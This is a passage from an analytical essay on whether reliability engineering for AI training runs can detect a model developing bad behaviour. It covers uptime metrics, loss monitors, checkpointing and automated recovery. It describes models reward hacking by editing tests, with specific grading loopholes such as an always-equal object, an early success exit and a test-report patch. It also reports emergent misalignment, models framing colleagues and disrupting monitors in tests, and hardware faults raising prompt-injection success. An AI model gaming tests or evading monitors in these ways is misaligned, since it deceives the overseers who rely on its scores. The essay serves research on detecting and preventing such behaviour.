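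This happened in serving, and customers caused it, not the model. The same mistake could also happen in a training run. Suppose the average score on the programming exercises jumps overnight. The infrastructure engineer checks for a fault, finds none, and moves on. The researchers changed a setting the day before, so they conclude that the change worked. The safety team plans to test the model when the run ends. Each response is reasonable, but nobody reads the model's attempts to see whether it has started editing the tests.

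Early in his interview, Underwood mentions that an AI system told to make code pass a test will often change the test instead of the code. He finds this very human, since inexperienced programmers do it too. He offers it as a side note about coding, and the conversation moves on to where AI saves engineers work.

### Giving someone the gap

One remedy is to make somebody responsible for what happens between teams. Anthropic gives AIRE this role in serving. In the job posting, Anthropic says reliability "transcends any single team's boundaries" and asks for people who notice where systems join and feel responsible even for systems they don't own. An SRE with that attitude would be useful in training too, but the posting is about delivering Claude to customers.

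SREs could also contribute without becoming experts in AI safety. Barnes, the product manager in the Gemini interview, suggests they write smoke tests, which are quick checks for the failures that would do the most damage. He also wants them to monitor how often safety filters block something, because a jump from 5% to 10% probably means something has changed. Both suggestions are about models in use. Measuring the filter rate requires users, but engineers could run smoke tests on every checkpoint during training. One test could give the model an impossible exercise with an editable test file and see what it does.

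Anthropic's April 2026 job posting *Research Engineer, RL Infrastructure and Reliability (Knowledge Work)* describes the closest thing to an owner for this gap in training. The team builds the exercises and evaluations that teach Claude to do office work. It wants a "dedicated reliability owner" who uses SLOs and load tests, as an SRE would, but who also understands what an evaluation measures and can tell when it has become "stale or gameable." Experience detecting reward hacking is preferred but not required.

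Unlike the hardware teams, this engineer would have reason to ask whether a rising score is real. Even so, Anthropic presents the job mainly as keeping runs stable, making evaluation results trustworthy and freeing researchers from dealing with incidents. The job covers one team's exercises, and the posting doesn't say whether the engineer may stop a run when the model has learned to game them.

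## What counts as a healthy training run

People who look after a training run can respond only to what their instruments show. The second premise of the charge against SRE is that these instruments can't reveal a change in the model's disposition. Underwood described the instruments in his 2024 talk on training metrics, where he recommended three measures and explained why he leaves out model quality, though he considers it more important than any of them.

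### Uptime, utilization and machine health

Underwood starts with uptime:

uptime = time spent making progress ÷ total time

By his definition, a run makes progress when it reads training data and the model gains an ability it didn't have before. If engineers test the model and find it worse than it was two days ago, he doesn't count those two days as uptime. Restarting from a six-hour-old checkpoint when a 30-minute-old one was available loses an extra five and a half hours of training, which the run has to repeat.

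Uptime in this sense depends on the model as well as the machines, so a dashboard can't show it until someone has tested the model. A run also counts as "up" while the model learns a hazardous behavior, such as cheating by editing its tests, because the model can then do something it couldn't do before.

Next comes efficiency, which engineers usually measure as model FLOPs utilization (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the arithmetic that chips do):

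model FLOPs utilization = observed tokens per second ÷ theoretical maximum tokens per second

Utilization figures are always low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Underwood says nobody reaches 70%. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), engineers training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model raised utilization from 11.67% to 34.22%, so the same chips could do the same work in about a third of the time. But a model can process tokens efficiently and still learn the wrong thing from them.

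Underwood's last measure is machine health:

machine health = reliable and trustworthy machines ÷ all the machines the company pays for

A machine is reliable if it boots, finds its own chips and connects to the network, and trustworthy if it also computes correctly. Some faulty chips return wrong answers without reporting an error, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Underwood says that sometimes the only symptom is that the model comes out wrong. In those cases, engineers need to measure the model to know that a machine is unhealthy.

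### How Meta counts productive time

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied eleven months of work on two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. They leave out utilization because it is hard to apply across a cluster that runs many kinds of jobs. Their main measure is the effective training time ratio:

effective training time ratio = *R* ÷ (*Q* + *R* + *U*)

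*R* is productive running time, *Q* is time spent waiting in the queue, and *U* is unproductive running time. A job that waits for 4 hours, loses 6 to interruptions and trains productively for 90 has a ratio of 0.90. The team estimates that Meta's largest, highest-priority jobs achieved about that ratio.

The measure depends on what "productive" means, which Kokolis and colleagues acknowledge is open to interpretation. They count all of a job's running time as productive except the time it spends saving checkpoints, restarting after an interruption, and repeating work it had done since the last checkpoint. They couldn't reliably track these losses across the clusters, so they assumed plausible values, such as five minutes for a restart.

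The ratio is also meant to exclude failures in users' own code, which makes sense because its purpose is to assess the cluster. But this means a run could train on mislabeled data for a month and still score 0.90. Underwood would subtract that month from uptime once he discovered the error.

### Loss and gradient norm

Two other common measures, the loss and the gradient norm, come from the training process itself. The gradient norm is the overall size of the change that a training step calls for. If the gradient contains the numbers *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, one for each parameter, its norm is √(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*ₙ²). *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, treats the loss, the gradient norm and the size of the parameters as key signals of whether training is stable.

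*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the exact rules of the monitor used for the model's successors. The monitor checks only the training loss, which it reads every 30 minutes. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once, the software returns the run to an earlier checkpoint. Crossing looser thresholds only triggers a notification. The team chose these numbers for a run whose loss was normally about 0.9.

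A loss monitor like this is good at finding sudden, large disturbances, but a change in disposition may be neither sudden nor large. If a new habit affects one token in 100,000 and raises the loss on that token by 1, the average loss rises by 0.00001. The largest K2-Horizon model's loss ordinarily fluctuated by about 0.01 from step to step, a thousand times as much. In reinforcement learning, the change may not count as an error at all, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

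A large change in what a model can do may also not show up in the loss. When the K2-Horizon team trained a smaller model with 3.7 billion parameters, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, fell by about 28 percentage points and its score on grade-school math problems fell by about 15, without a spike in the loss. Both scores recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. The model may have lost knowledge for a while or merely started answering in a way the test didn't accept.

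Loss and gradient norm are also not especially good at predicting failure, which is their main use. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compared prediction methods on 100 training runs that failed and 200 that didn't. With each method set to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs, a rule based on loss spikes caught 17% of the failures, one based on the gradient norm caught 30%, and a statistical model that used the shape of the curves caught 41%. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run with a deliberately introduced numerical fault. The pattern of parameter updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while both the loss and the gradient norm were still falling.

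Silent data corruption can be even harder to see. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports experiments on faulty machines from a real fleet in which the loss stayed close to that of a healthy run while the parameters drifted toward a different solution. *TrainSDC* (2026) also warns that corruption can stay hidden while it degrades the finished model. Kokolis and colleagues say that such faults rarely led to complaints at Meta, but this is only mildly reassuring because users can't complain about faults they haven't noticed.

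### Why Underwood leaves out model quality

In the talk, Underwood extends his argument about model quality to training by comparing two imaginary runs. In one, the machines are up, the data is flowing and the parameters are changing, but the finished model is useless. He calls this a failure because the company has used electricity and achieved nothing. In the other, machines crash constantly and checkpoints won't load, yet after several months there is a model that does something new, which he says would be a mystery but not a failure.

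He also points out that infrastructure faults often cause bad models. Most of his examples are mundane. An engineer points the run at the wrong directory, and the model trains for eight hours on files that look close enough to the right ones. Somebody uses yesterday's configuration with today's model. The software that combines results from different machines misaligns them and produces meaningless results. An SRE who ignores model quality will therefore miss some infrastructure faults, which are an SRE's responsibility.

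Underwood leaves quality out of his basic set of measures. He says it is hard to measure, imprecise and slow, and doesn't show what went wrong. Developers have since reduced some of these problems.

The health of a training run is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what a good model is. A team can check whether a run is deteriorating without settling that disagreement, by giving every checkpoint the same test and looking for a drop in scores. It has to run the test the same way each time, because scores are sensitive to small details of the procedure. The K2-Horizon team changed its testing method between stages of training and warns readers not to treat the resulting jumps in its graphs as progress.

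Imprecision comes mostly from small samples. If a model gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 8 percentage points on a 36-question test and about 2 on a 500-question test. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on a small budget, mentions a 36-question evaluation whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it to 500 questions. A larger test costs more to run, and a small one is enough to detect a drop of 28 points.

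Developers now also evaluate models much more regularly during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, plots benchmark scores throughout reinforcement learning. The larger model's score on one set of programming tasks rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Coverage is still uneven, though. The K2-Horizon team plots benchmarks for its largest model but didn't run them during the first phase of pretraining, which covered 7 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. The team usually kept a permanent checkpoint for evaluation only every 5,000 steps, while the loss monitor ran twice an hour.

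Slow detection matters less for behavioral problems than for hardware failures. A dead machine can idle thousands of chips, so even a short delay wastes a lot of computing time. If an evaluation takes six hours to reveal that a model has become deceptive, the company has wasted six hours of training, but it can still fix the model before anyone relies on it. Delay is more serious if the model can affect real systems while it trains or if staff are already using its checkpoints.

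Underwood's objection about causes has held up best. If a machine is slow, engineers can find out which one, but from a bad evaluation score they learn only that something went wrong since the last good one. Hardware alarms can be ambiguous too. Kokolis and colleagues describe a common error in which a machine reports that the others haven't finished a shared operation in time. The network may be at fault, or another machine may be stuck loading data. A loss spike doesn't show its cause either, but the K2-Horizon team still went back to an earlier checkpoint after many of them. A measure can justify stopping a run even if finding the cause takes much longer.

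### Better scores and a worse disposition

Faster evaluations would answer Underwood's objections but wouldn't settle the premise, because they mostly measure how well a model does its tasks. The K2-Horizon team evaluated models during training to track progress and catch regressions, but lists the safety check as a last step, alongside preparing the finished model for use. A developer who works in this order can track a model's task performance for months before learning anything about its disposition.

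A model's task score and its broader behavior can change at different times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In the open models it tested, this typically appeared only after the model had done 75% to 100% of its learning on the task. Anyone watching only the task score would have seen it level off and concluded that little was still changing.

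More task evaluations wouldn't necessarily help. If no test gives an increasingly deceptive model an opportunity to deceive anyone, every score can rise.

### Two runs with the same dashboard

In an invented example, a company trains two copies of a model on programming exercises, using the same settings but different random seeds. As in the earlier example, the model can edit the test files. The company also tests both copies on a benchmark with locked test files.

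In Run A, the model passes the tests for 80% of the exercises by writing working programs. In Run B, it also passes 80%, but in a tenth of those cases it edits the tests instead. It does this on exercises it could have solved, because editing is quicker.

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 96% | 96% |
| Model FLOPs utilization | 38% | 38% |
| Machine health | 99% | 99% |
| Effective training time ratio | 0.93 | 0.93 |
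| Loss and gradient norm | No spikes | No spikes |
| Average training score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Benchmark with locked tests | 80% | 80% |
| Passing programs that fail a clean copy of the tests | 0% | 10% |

Only the last row distinguishes the runs, and neither Underwood nor Meta's team uses that measure. The benchmark doesn't help because the model in Run B is just as capable as the other model when it can't cheat. If it cheated on exercises it couldn't solve, its training score would rise above its benchmark score, and someone comparing the two might become suspicious. Verma advises auditing a model's behavior when those scores diverge, and mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

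Chance alone could plausibly explain why the runs differed. *SimHack* (2026) recorded each step of 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming tasks. When reward hacking began depended on the model's initial tendency to cheat, the training settings, and randomness during training.

Better analysis of the existing logs wouldn't solve the problem in general. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training with an automatic grader that accepts some wrong answers. If the grader accepts 1,000 answers, it gives them the same marks whether all of them are right or 100 are wrong, so the training software makes the same updates and writes the same logs. An alarm that uses only those logs must go off equally often in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

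The proof assumes that the logs contain no information about correctness except the grader's marks. An engineer who reads the answers and understands the task can supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small model that had to replace digits in a sequence, with a grader that checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the model, 95.2% were correct. Their checks were always right, which is easy to ensure for digits but much harder for a large program or a legal memo.

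### What the extra measurement would cost

For the invented runs, the easiest check is to rerun each passing program against a clean copy of the tests, which takes a little extra computing and no human judgment. However, this catches only cheating that tampers with the tests, and someone has to anticipate that kind of cheating to add the check.

A more general method is to have a second model read a random sample of passing attempts and look for anything suspicious. If a share *s* of the passes are fake, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. At the 10% in Run B, a sample of 50 would contain no fakes only 0.5% of the time. If only 1% were fake, the company would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one. The second model would also have to recognize the fake when it read it.

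Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and 43.8% of that went on generating attempts, about 25,000 at each step. If reading an attempt costs no more than generating one, checking 300 at every step would add at most about $14,000, or half a percent of the budget. Xiaomi does audit attempts for reward hacking throughout training and logs the share it confirms. Its engineers can therefore track at least one behavioral hazard during the run, although the audits catch only the cheating that the auditors recognize.

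Checking whether a bad habit has spread beyond programming requires a different test. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) asks each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for, and has another model grade each answer twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. It calls a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the answers are misaligned, which means at least five of the 72. Grading takes only 144 short calls per checkpoint, but with so few questions, chance can easily change the result. A model whose true rate of misaligned answers is 8% will pass about 31% of the time by giving four or fewer misaligned answers.

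A larger sample doesn't help if the questions never recreate the situation that triggers the behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. With added instructions that resembled the original coding data, it again gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

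People's time is likely to cost more than the computing. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports auditing the training exercises before launch and the model's attempts throughout the run, which led to 305 fixes across 114 collections of exercises. In each case, someone had to work out whether the model had cheated, the exercise was broken, or both.

Kokolis and colleagues noticed that Meta's recorded failure rate tended to rise when engineers added a new health check, because the check exposed faults that had probably been there all along. A behavioral check would have the same effect, so a reliability team with a target for healthy runs would look worse after adding one.

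## What automated recovery restores

The third premise of the charge is that reliability teams' standard responses to trouble favor keeping the run going. On a training cluster the standard response is automated recovery, and the engineers who build it openly say that this is its aim. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, one of the most complete of these systems. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built it to waste as little training time as possible.

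### From a fault to a running job

Over three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs. In 72% of the incidents, a clear sign such as an error message showed what had failed. In another 11%, which were harder to explain, a job hung, slowed down or produced a NaN ("not a number," the result of an impossible calculation). In the remaining 17%, people stopped a job to change its code or data.

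ByteRobust queries each machine for operating system faults every 2 seconds, GPU faults every 10 seconds and network faults every 30 seconds. It also monitors the loss and gradient norm, and flags a fivefold jump in either as a sign of trouble.

When a fault points to a single machine, as when a GPU disappears, the software immediately stops the job and removes that machine. Otherwise it tests the chips and the connections between them. If every test passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it reverts recent changes to the training code. ByteDance calls this step a "rollback," but it does not change the model.

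As a last resort, ByteRobust reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. With 24 machines, it might try six groups of four, then regroup them into six different groups. If one group fails each time, the faulty machine is the only one in both failing groups. In 19 large jobs, ByteRobust needed this for about 1% of failures. Removing an obviously faulty machine resolved 33%, retrying resolved 23%, and reverting code resolved 9%.

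ByteRobust sometimes removes machines before finding out which one is at fault. If a job hangs, it may remove a whole group of eight, although usually only one or two are broken. Losing six good machines out of more than a thousand wastes less computing time than leaving the rest idle during an investigation. Spare machines that have already passed their checks take over, and the job restarts from a checkpoint. Each machine stores a backup copy of its checkpoint on a machine outside its group, so that the copy survives if the whole group is removed.

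The last step is to verify that the run has resumed correctly. After a code change, engineers sometimes go back a few extra steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. This is an excellent test of whether the run is on the same path as before, but it would not catch a model that had started to cheat, because the resumed run would reproduce the cheating exactly.

With this system, a model with more than 70 billion parameters trained on 9,600 GPUs for three months, and up to 97% of that time was productive. Wan and colleagues report that recovery from a common type of GPU error took 93 seconds on average, down from 518 seconds with the earlier practice of stress testing.

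Restarting first and investigating later makes sense for hardware faults because the suspect machine has been removed from the job. In one case, a job hung while ByteDance was evaluating the model. ByteRobust removed six machines and resumed the job, and several days of testing then showed that two of them had defective cores. If the evaluation had instead shown that the model was deceptive, removing machines would not have helped, because the problem would have been in the model, which a recovery system is designed to restore.

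### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating the work done since the last one after a failure. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) briefly derives the usual compromise between the two, which J. W. Young published in 1974.

Let *S* be the time training stops for each save, *F* the average time between failures, *T* the interval between checkpoints and *R* the time a restart takes. There are *F* ÷ *T* saves between one failure and the next. A failure is equally likely to come at any point in an interval, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. The total time lost per failure is therefore:

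lost time = (*F* ÷ *T*) × *S* + *T* ÷ 2 + *R*

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to *T* to zero:

−*FS* ÷ *T*² + 1/2 = 0, so *T* = √(2*SF*)

If a save takes 30 seconds and the cluster fails every 3 hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 10,800), or 805 seconds (about 13 minutes). Saving then takes 30 ÷ 805 of the time, or 3.7%. Repeated work takes another 3.7%, for a total of about 7.5%, not counting the restarts themselves. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the waste is smallest when saving and repeated work take equal amounts of time. Saving every 5 minutes would waste 11.4% of the time, and saving every hour would waste 17.5%.

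The formula also shows why engineers work hard to make saves faster. In one of ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, each ByteRobust save delayed training by only 0.02 seconds. With a failure every 3 hours, the best interval between saves would then be about 21 seconds. A training step at Meta's largest scale takes about 20 seconds, so it makes sense to save at every step, as ByteRobust can.

Every term in the formula is an amount of computing time. A checkpoint's value in the formula is the work it saves from being repeated, whether or not the saved model is honest. The formula gives no value to an old checkpoint once a newer one exists, although the old one may be the only copy of the model from before a bad behavior developed.

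The derivation also assumes that engineers learn of a fault quickly. If they learn of it only after the next save, the newest checkpoint already contains the damage. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, though they warn that frequent saves put a heavy load on networks and storage. They are considering hardware faults, which they expect to be detected within minutes or hours, but a behavioral evaluation might reveal a problem that began weeks earlier. Ten checkpoints saved 13 minutes apart cover only about two hours, so they would all contain the problem.

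Keeping older checkpoints needn't be expensive. We estimated earlier that each checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 700 gigabytes. Keeping one a day for three months would therefore take 63 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. But a company that planned only for machine failures would have no reason to keep older checkpoints.

### What a restart brings back

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the run's position in the training data, and the state of the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes. The optimizer's state includes running averages of recent gradients. Without them, the first steps after a restart would differ from those of an uninterrupted run. The saved data position lets the run resume without skipping or repeating text.

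With all three, a run can continue as if the failure had never happened. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance does this exactly. Its engineers record the random choices made in training and fix the order in which chips add numbers together, because rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Healthy machines that start from the same checkpoint with the same data, code and communication schedule then produce bit-for-bit identical results. This changes the time per step by less than 0.01% and has cut debugging time by 70%.

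Suppose the model in the programming example starts editing tests at step 4,000. The cluster saves a checkpoint at step 5,000, and a machine fails at step 5,040. The restart restores the model from step 5,000, which already edits tests, and nothing in the recovery procedure checks for this behavior.

Now suppose the machine fails at step 4,020 and the last checkpoint is from step 3,990. The restart happens to erase the first signs of the habit, but the flawed grader is still in place, so the model will probably learn to cheat again. If the run is fully deterministic, the model certainly will, because it will make the same attempts, receive the same scores and change in the same way.

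Restoring a checkpoint undoes only what the model learned after that checkpoint was saved. Even if the checkpoint is early enough and the grader has been repaired, effects outside the run remain. For example, restoring the checkpoint does not change copies that staff have made of later checkpoints, or other models trained on the model's answers.

In reinforcement learning, recovery also has to preserve the model's progress on unfinished attempts. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) preserves this progress when a machine fails, and reached 80% productive time in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. *Belayer* (2026) also restores the environment (the files and programs the model is working with) to match the steps the model has already taken. If the model had edited a test file just before the crash, a faithful recovery would bring back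 the edited file.

Newer systems recover from failures without returning to an earlier checkpoint. *PHOENIX* (2026) copies the training state to other machines at every step, replaces a failed machine with a spare, and repairs the connections without restarting the whole job. Because no training progress is lost, recovery doesn't accidentally remove behaviors the model has learned.

The same machinery could help a team fix a behavioral problem it has discovered. ByteRobust can apply a change to code or data and resume training in about a minute, so a corrected grader could be in place almost immediately. If engineers mark a change as urgent, the run stops to apply it. Less critical changes wait for the next failure, or for 24 hours if nothing fails. Waiting is efficient for a change that only makes the software faster, but if a grader fix waited too, the model could spend another day learning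 to cheat.

### When the hardware gets the arithmetic wrong

Recovery protects the model as well as the schedule. Silent data corruption can put a chip's wrong results into the model. Google has estimated that this happens every week or two when it trains Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions of Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs to silent corruption and other numerical faults, all traced to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Evaluations of the model revealed some of these faults.

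*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by researchers from Harvard and Amazon, studies 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of this corruption. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. Their software ensured that healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

Researchers measured the damage from faulty machines at three levels. First they compared the results of individual calculations inside the model, replacing each wrong result with the right one so that errors couldn't build up. Then they let errors build up within a training step and compared the gradients, resetting the parameters afterward. Finally they let the faulty machines train without any correction.

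Individual results were sometimes wildly wrong, but the error in a whole step's gradient was at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. As these errors accumulated during pretraining, they caused the parameter drift described earlier, which wasn't visible in the loss. The parameters drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though some machines made far more errors than others. The researchers concluded that corruption mostly nudges the run onto a different path, and that training itself then carries it further away.

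The researchers also trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one reading comprehension test, the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right, and most of the others scored within about a point of it. But on one machine the loss spiked near the end of training, and the finished model got nothing right. The loss also spiked on two other machines, but earlier in the run, and those models recovered.

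Corruption usually changed a model's answers no more than reshuffling the training data did. On the same test, most models trained on faulty machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most about 6% of the answers, while a model trained on the healthy machine with the data in a different order disagreed on 6.7%. However, the study covered single machines and fairly short runs, and the researchers note that corruption might do more harm in longer runs.

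ByteDance has since built two systems specifically for these faults. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, AEGIS, which checks selected calculations during training and repeats suspicious ones when a chip would otherwise be idle. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure, such as a crash or a NaN. The chip maker's diagnostic tests caught just two of eight faulty machines. When AEGIS confirms a fault, engineers can restart the run from an earlier checkpoint.

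The second system, SDCHunter, has handled 40 incidents. It looks for the faulty GPU by replaying the exact work that went wrong, because many faults appear only with particular calculations and numbers. Zheng and colleagues describe one run that engineers restarted ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked at different steps in some attempts and not at all in others, which convinced the engineers that the hardware was to blame and not their code. Zheng and colleagues also estimate that if a fault shows up in the loss only once in 10,000 steps, ten or more checkpoints may be corrupted before anyone notices. About 40% of the faults they studied first appeared around a year after the GPU entered service, so testing new machines isn't enough.

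Automated recovery protects the model as well as the training schedule, which weakens the criticism that reliability engineers care only about uptime. But it protects the model only by keeping the arithmetic correct, which doesn't help if the grader rewards cheating.

### Disposition after a hardware fault

No study appears to have tested whether corrupted training changes a model's disposition. The Harvard and Amazon team measured loss, parameters and answers to multiple-choice questions. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) carried out 7,664 training runs with simulated defects in a single GPU and measured loss, convergence and the quality of the final model. Models tolerated infrequent faults, but faults in certain circuits and number formats could ruin a run.

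Studies of how to limit the damage use similar measures. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) tracked spikes in the loss and lasting changes to the parameters, and found that recomputing the latest step when something looks wrong largely prevents both. *TrainSDC* identifies a part of the model's attention mechanism where faults do lasting harm to training. Its protections kept the training of two small models close to a fault-free run and added 2% to 7% to the running time.

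The nearest evidence comes from models that had already finished training. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents after flipping two random bits in a single parameter. In scenarios where the models had an opportunity to do harm, one model's rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2%, while the rates for two others fell slightly, from 5.6% to 3.4% and from 5.6% to 4.5%. The researchers say better statistics are needed to tell such changes from ordinary variation between runs.

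The researchers also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. On average, the faults barely changed how often these attacks worked. The researchers then took one fault that had made an attack succeed and tested it on every task. With this fault, attacks worked 43% of the time instead of 31%, while the agent's success at its intended tasks went from 56% to 58%. A hardware error can therefore make a model less safe without making it worse at its tasks. Because this fault was chosen for having already made an attack succeed, the result is little evidence of how common such faults are.

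It is unknown whether the same happens when the error occurs during training. Further training might correct the error or build on it. Even if corruption usually acts like reshuffling the data, it could affect when a model starts to cheat, since randomness in training influenced when reward hacking began in the *SimHack* experiments. The paired machines would be a good way to find out. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the healthy machine, one on the faulty machine, and a third on the healthy machine with reshuffled data. They could then give all three the smoke test suggested earlier, an impossible exercise with an editable test file.

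## Training runs that go well and produce a badly behaved model

A model can also behave badly even if every chip computed correctly during training. In the cases below, the machines worked, the runs finished, and people found the problem only by looking at the model's behavior.

### A flipped sign at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train a language model on human judgments. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and one of its tasks was to continue an excerpt from a book in a positive, happy way. Labelers picked the best of four continuations at a time. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which text people will prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly.

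A model that optimizes such a score without restraint stops writing English. In one test it produced strings like "easily easily easily!" The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

*R* = *r* − *β* × ln(*π* ÷ *ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a piece of text, *π* is the probability that the model in training writes that text, *ρ* is the probability that the original model writes it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The original model would almost never write gibberish, so *ρ* is tiny and the penalty is large.

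During the project, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, because flipping all of *R* turns the penalty for drifting into a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The natural reading is that the two minus signs canceled for that term, which left:

*R* = −*r* − *β* × ln(*π* ÷ *ρ*)

Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the reward model gives −3 to both a fluent, offensive sentence and a line of gibberish. The logarithm is 2 for the sentence and 40 for the gibberish. If the bug had flipped the sign of all of *R*, the gibberish would get 3 + 4 = 7 and the sentence only 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, so the model would learn to write gibberish. With the actual bug, the sentence gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the gibberish gets 3 − 4 = −1, so the model learns to write fluent English with the content that the reward model scores lowest.

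Ziegler and colleagues instructed labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

The fault was a wrong line of code, which a check on the machines would not have found. The reward curve might have revealed it, depending on which score it plotted. The reward the training software received would have gone up, as in any successful run, while the reward model's own score would have gone down. Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed the problem immediately.

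Ziegler and colleagues propose a remedy based on the Andon cord, which workers in Toyota's factories pull to stop the assembly line. With a similar mechanism, any labeler could have stopped the training. When their method collects judgments throughout the run, labelers keep rating text from the current model, so they would be the first to see it go wrong.

The same project produced another unwanted behavior without any bug. The team trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and the models learned to copy from them. When summarizing news, they copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labelers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit posts. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the team suspected that some labelers only checked for copied sentences because that was quick. The scores were high but didn't measure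 what the team wanted, and the team's quality control missed this.

### Cheating on tests and framing colleagues

Many exercises now use automatic tests instead of labelers, so a model can cheat on the tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports an experiment on what else changes in a model that learns to cheat this way. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the experiment and repeat it at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

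Anthropic's researchers introduced a model to some ways to cheat, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on invented documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from the company's own training program, where the cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. Training on the invented documents alone had no such effect, so the reinforcement learning seemed to be responsible.

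Researchers outside Anthropic don't have Claude's parameters or the details of Anthropic's training, so they couldn't tell whether the result would hold elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used programming contest problems and left three loopholes in the grading. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, exit with a success code before a test could fail, or add a file that changes how the testing software reports its results. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as laying out the reasoning in the right format.

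In one version, the prompt described the cheats and included an instruction not to use them. All four models still learned to use them at most of the settings the team tried. In the other version, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the models had trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts describing them. Before reinforcement learning, these models cheated very rarely without a hint. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to cheat reliably without one, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

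The team gave the models six tests of misbehavior, including one with an opportunity to frame a colleague and one with an opportunity to disrupt a monitoring system. These are the results for the Olmo models that had learned to cheat from documents, each trained twice with different random seeds:

| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
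| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The misbehavior was uneven, which the averages don't show. In the first run of Olmo 7B, the framing test alone accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points.

Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the holes closed, to isolate the effect of cheating. The larger Olmo model behaved clearly worse when it had been able to cheat. The evidence for the smaller one is weaker because its comparison model also drifted slightly toward misbehavior. Unlike Anthropic, the team found that the documents alone made two of the four models behave worse, before any reinforcement learning.

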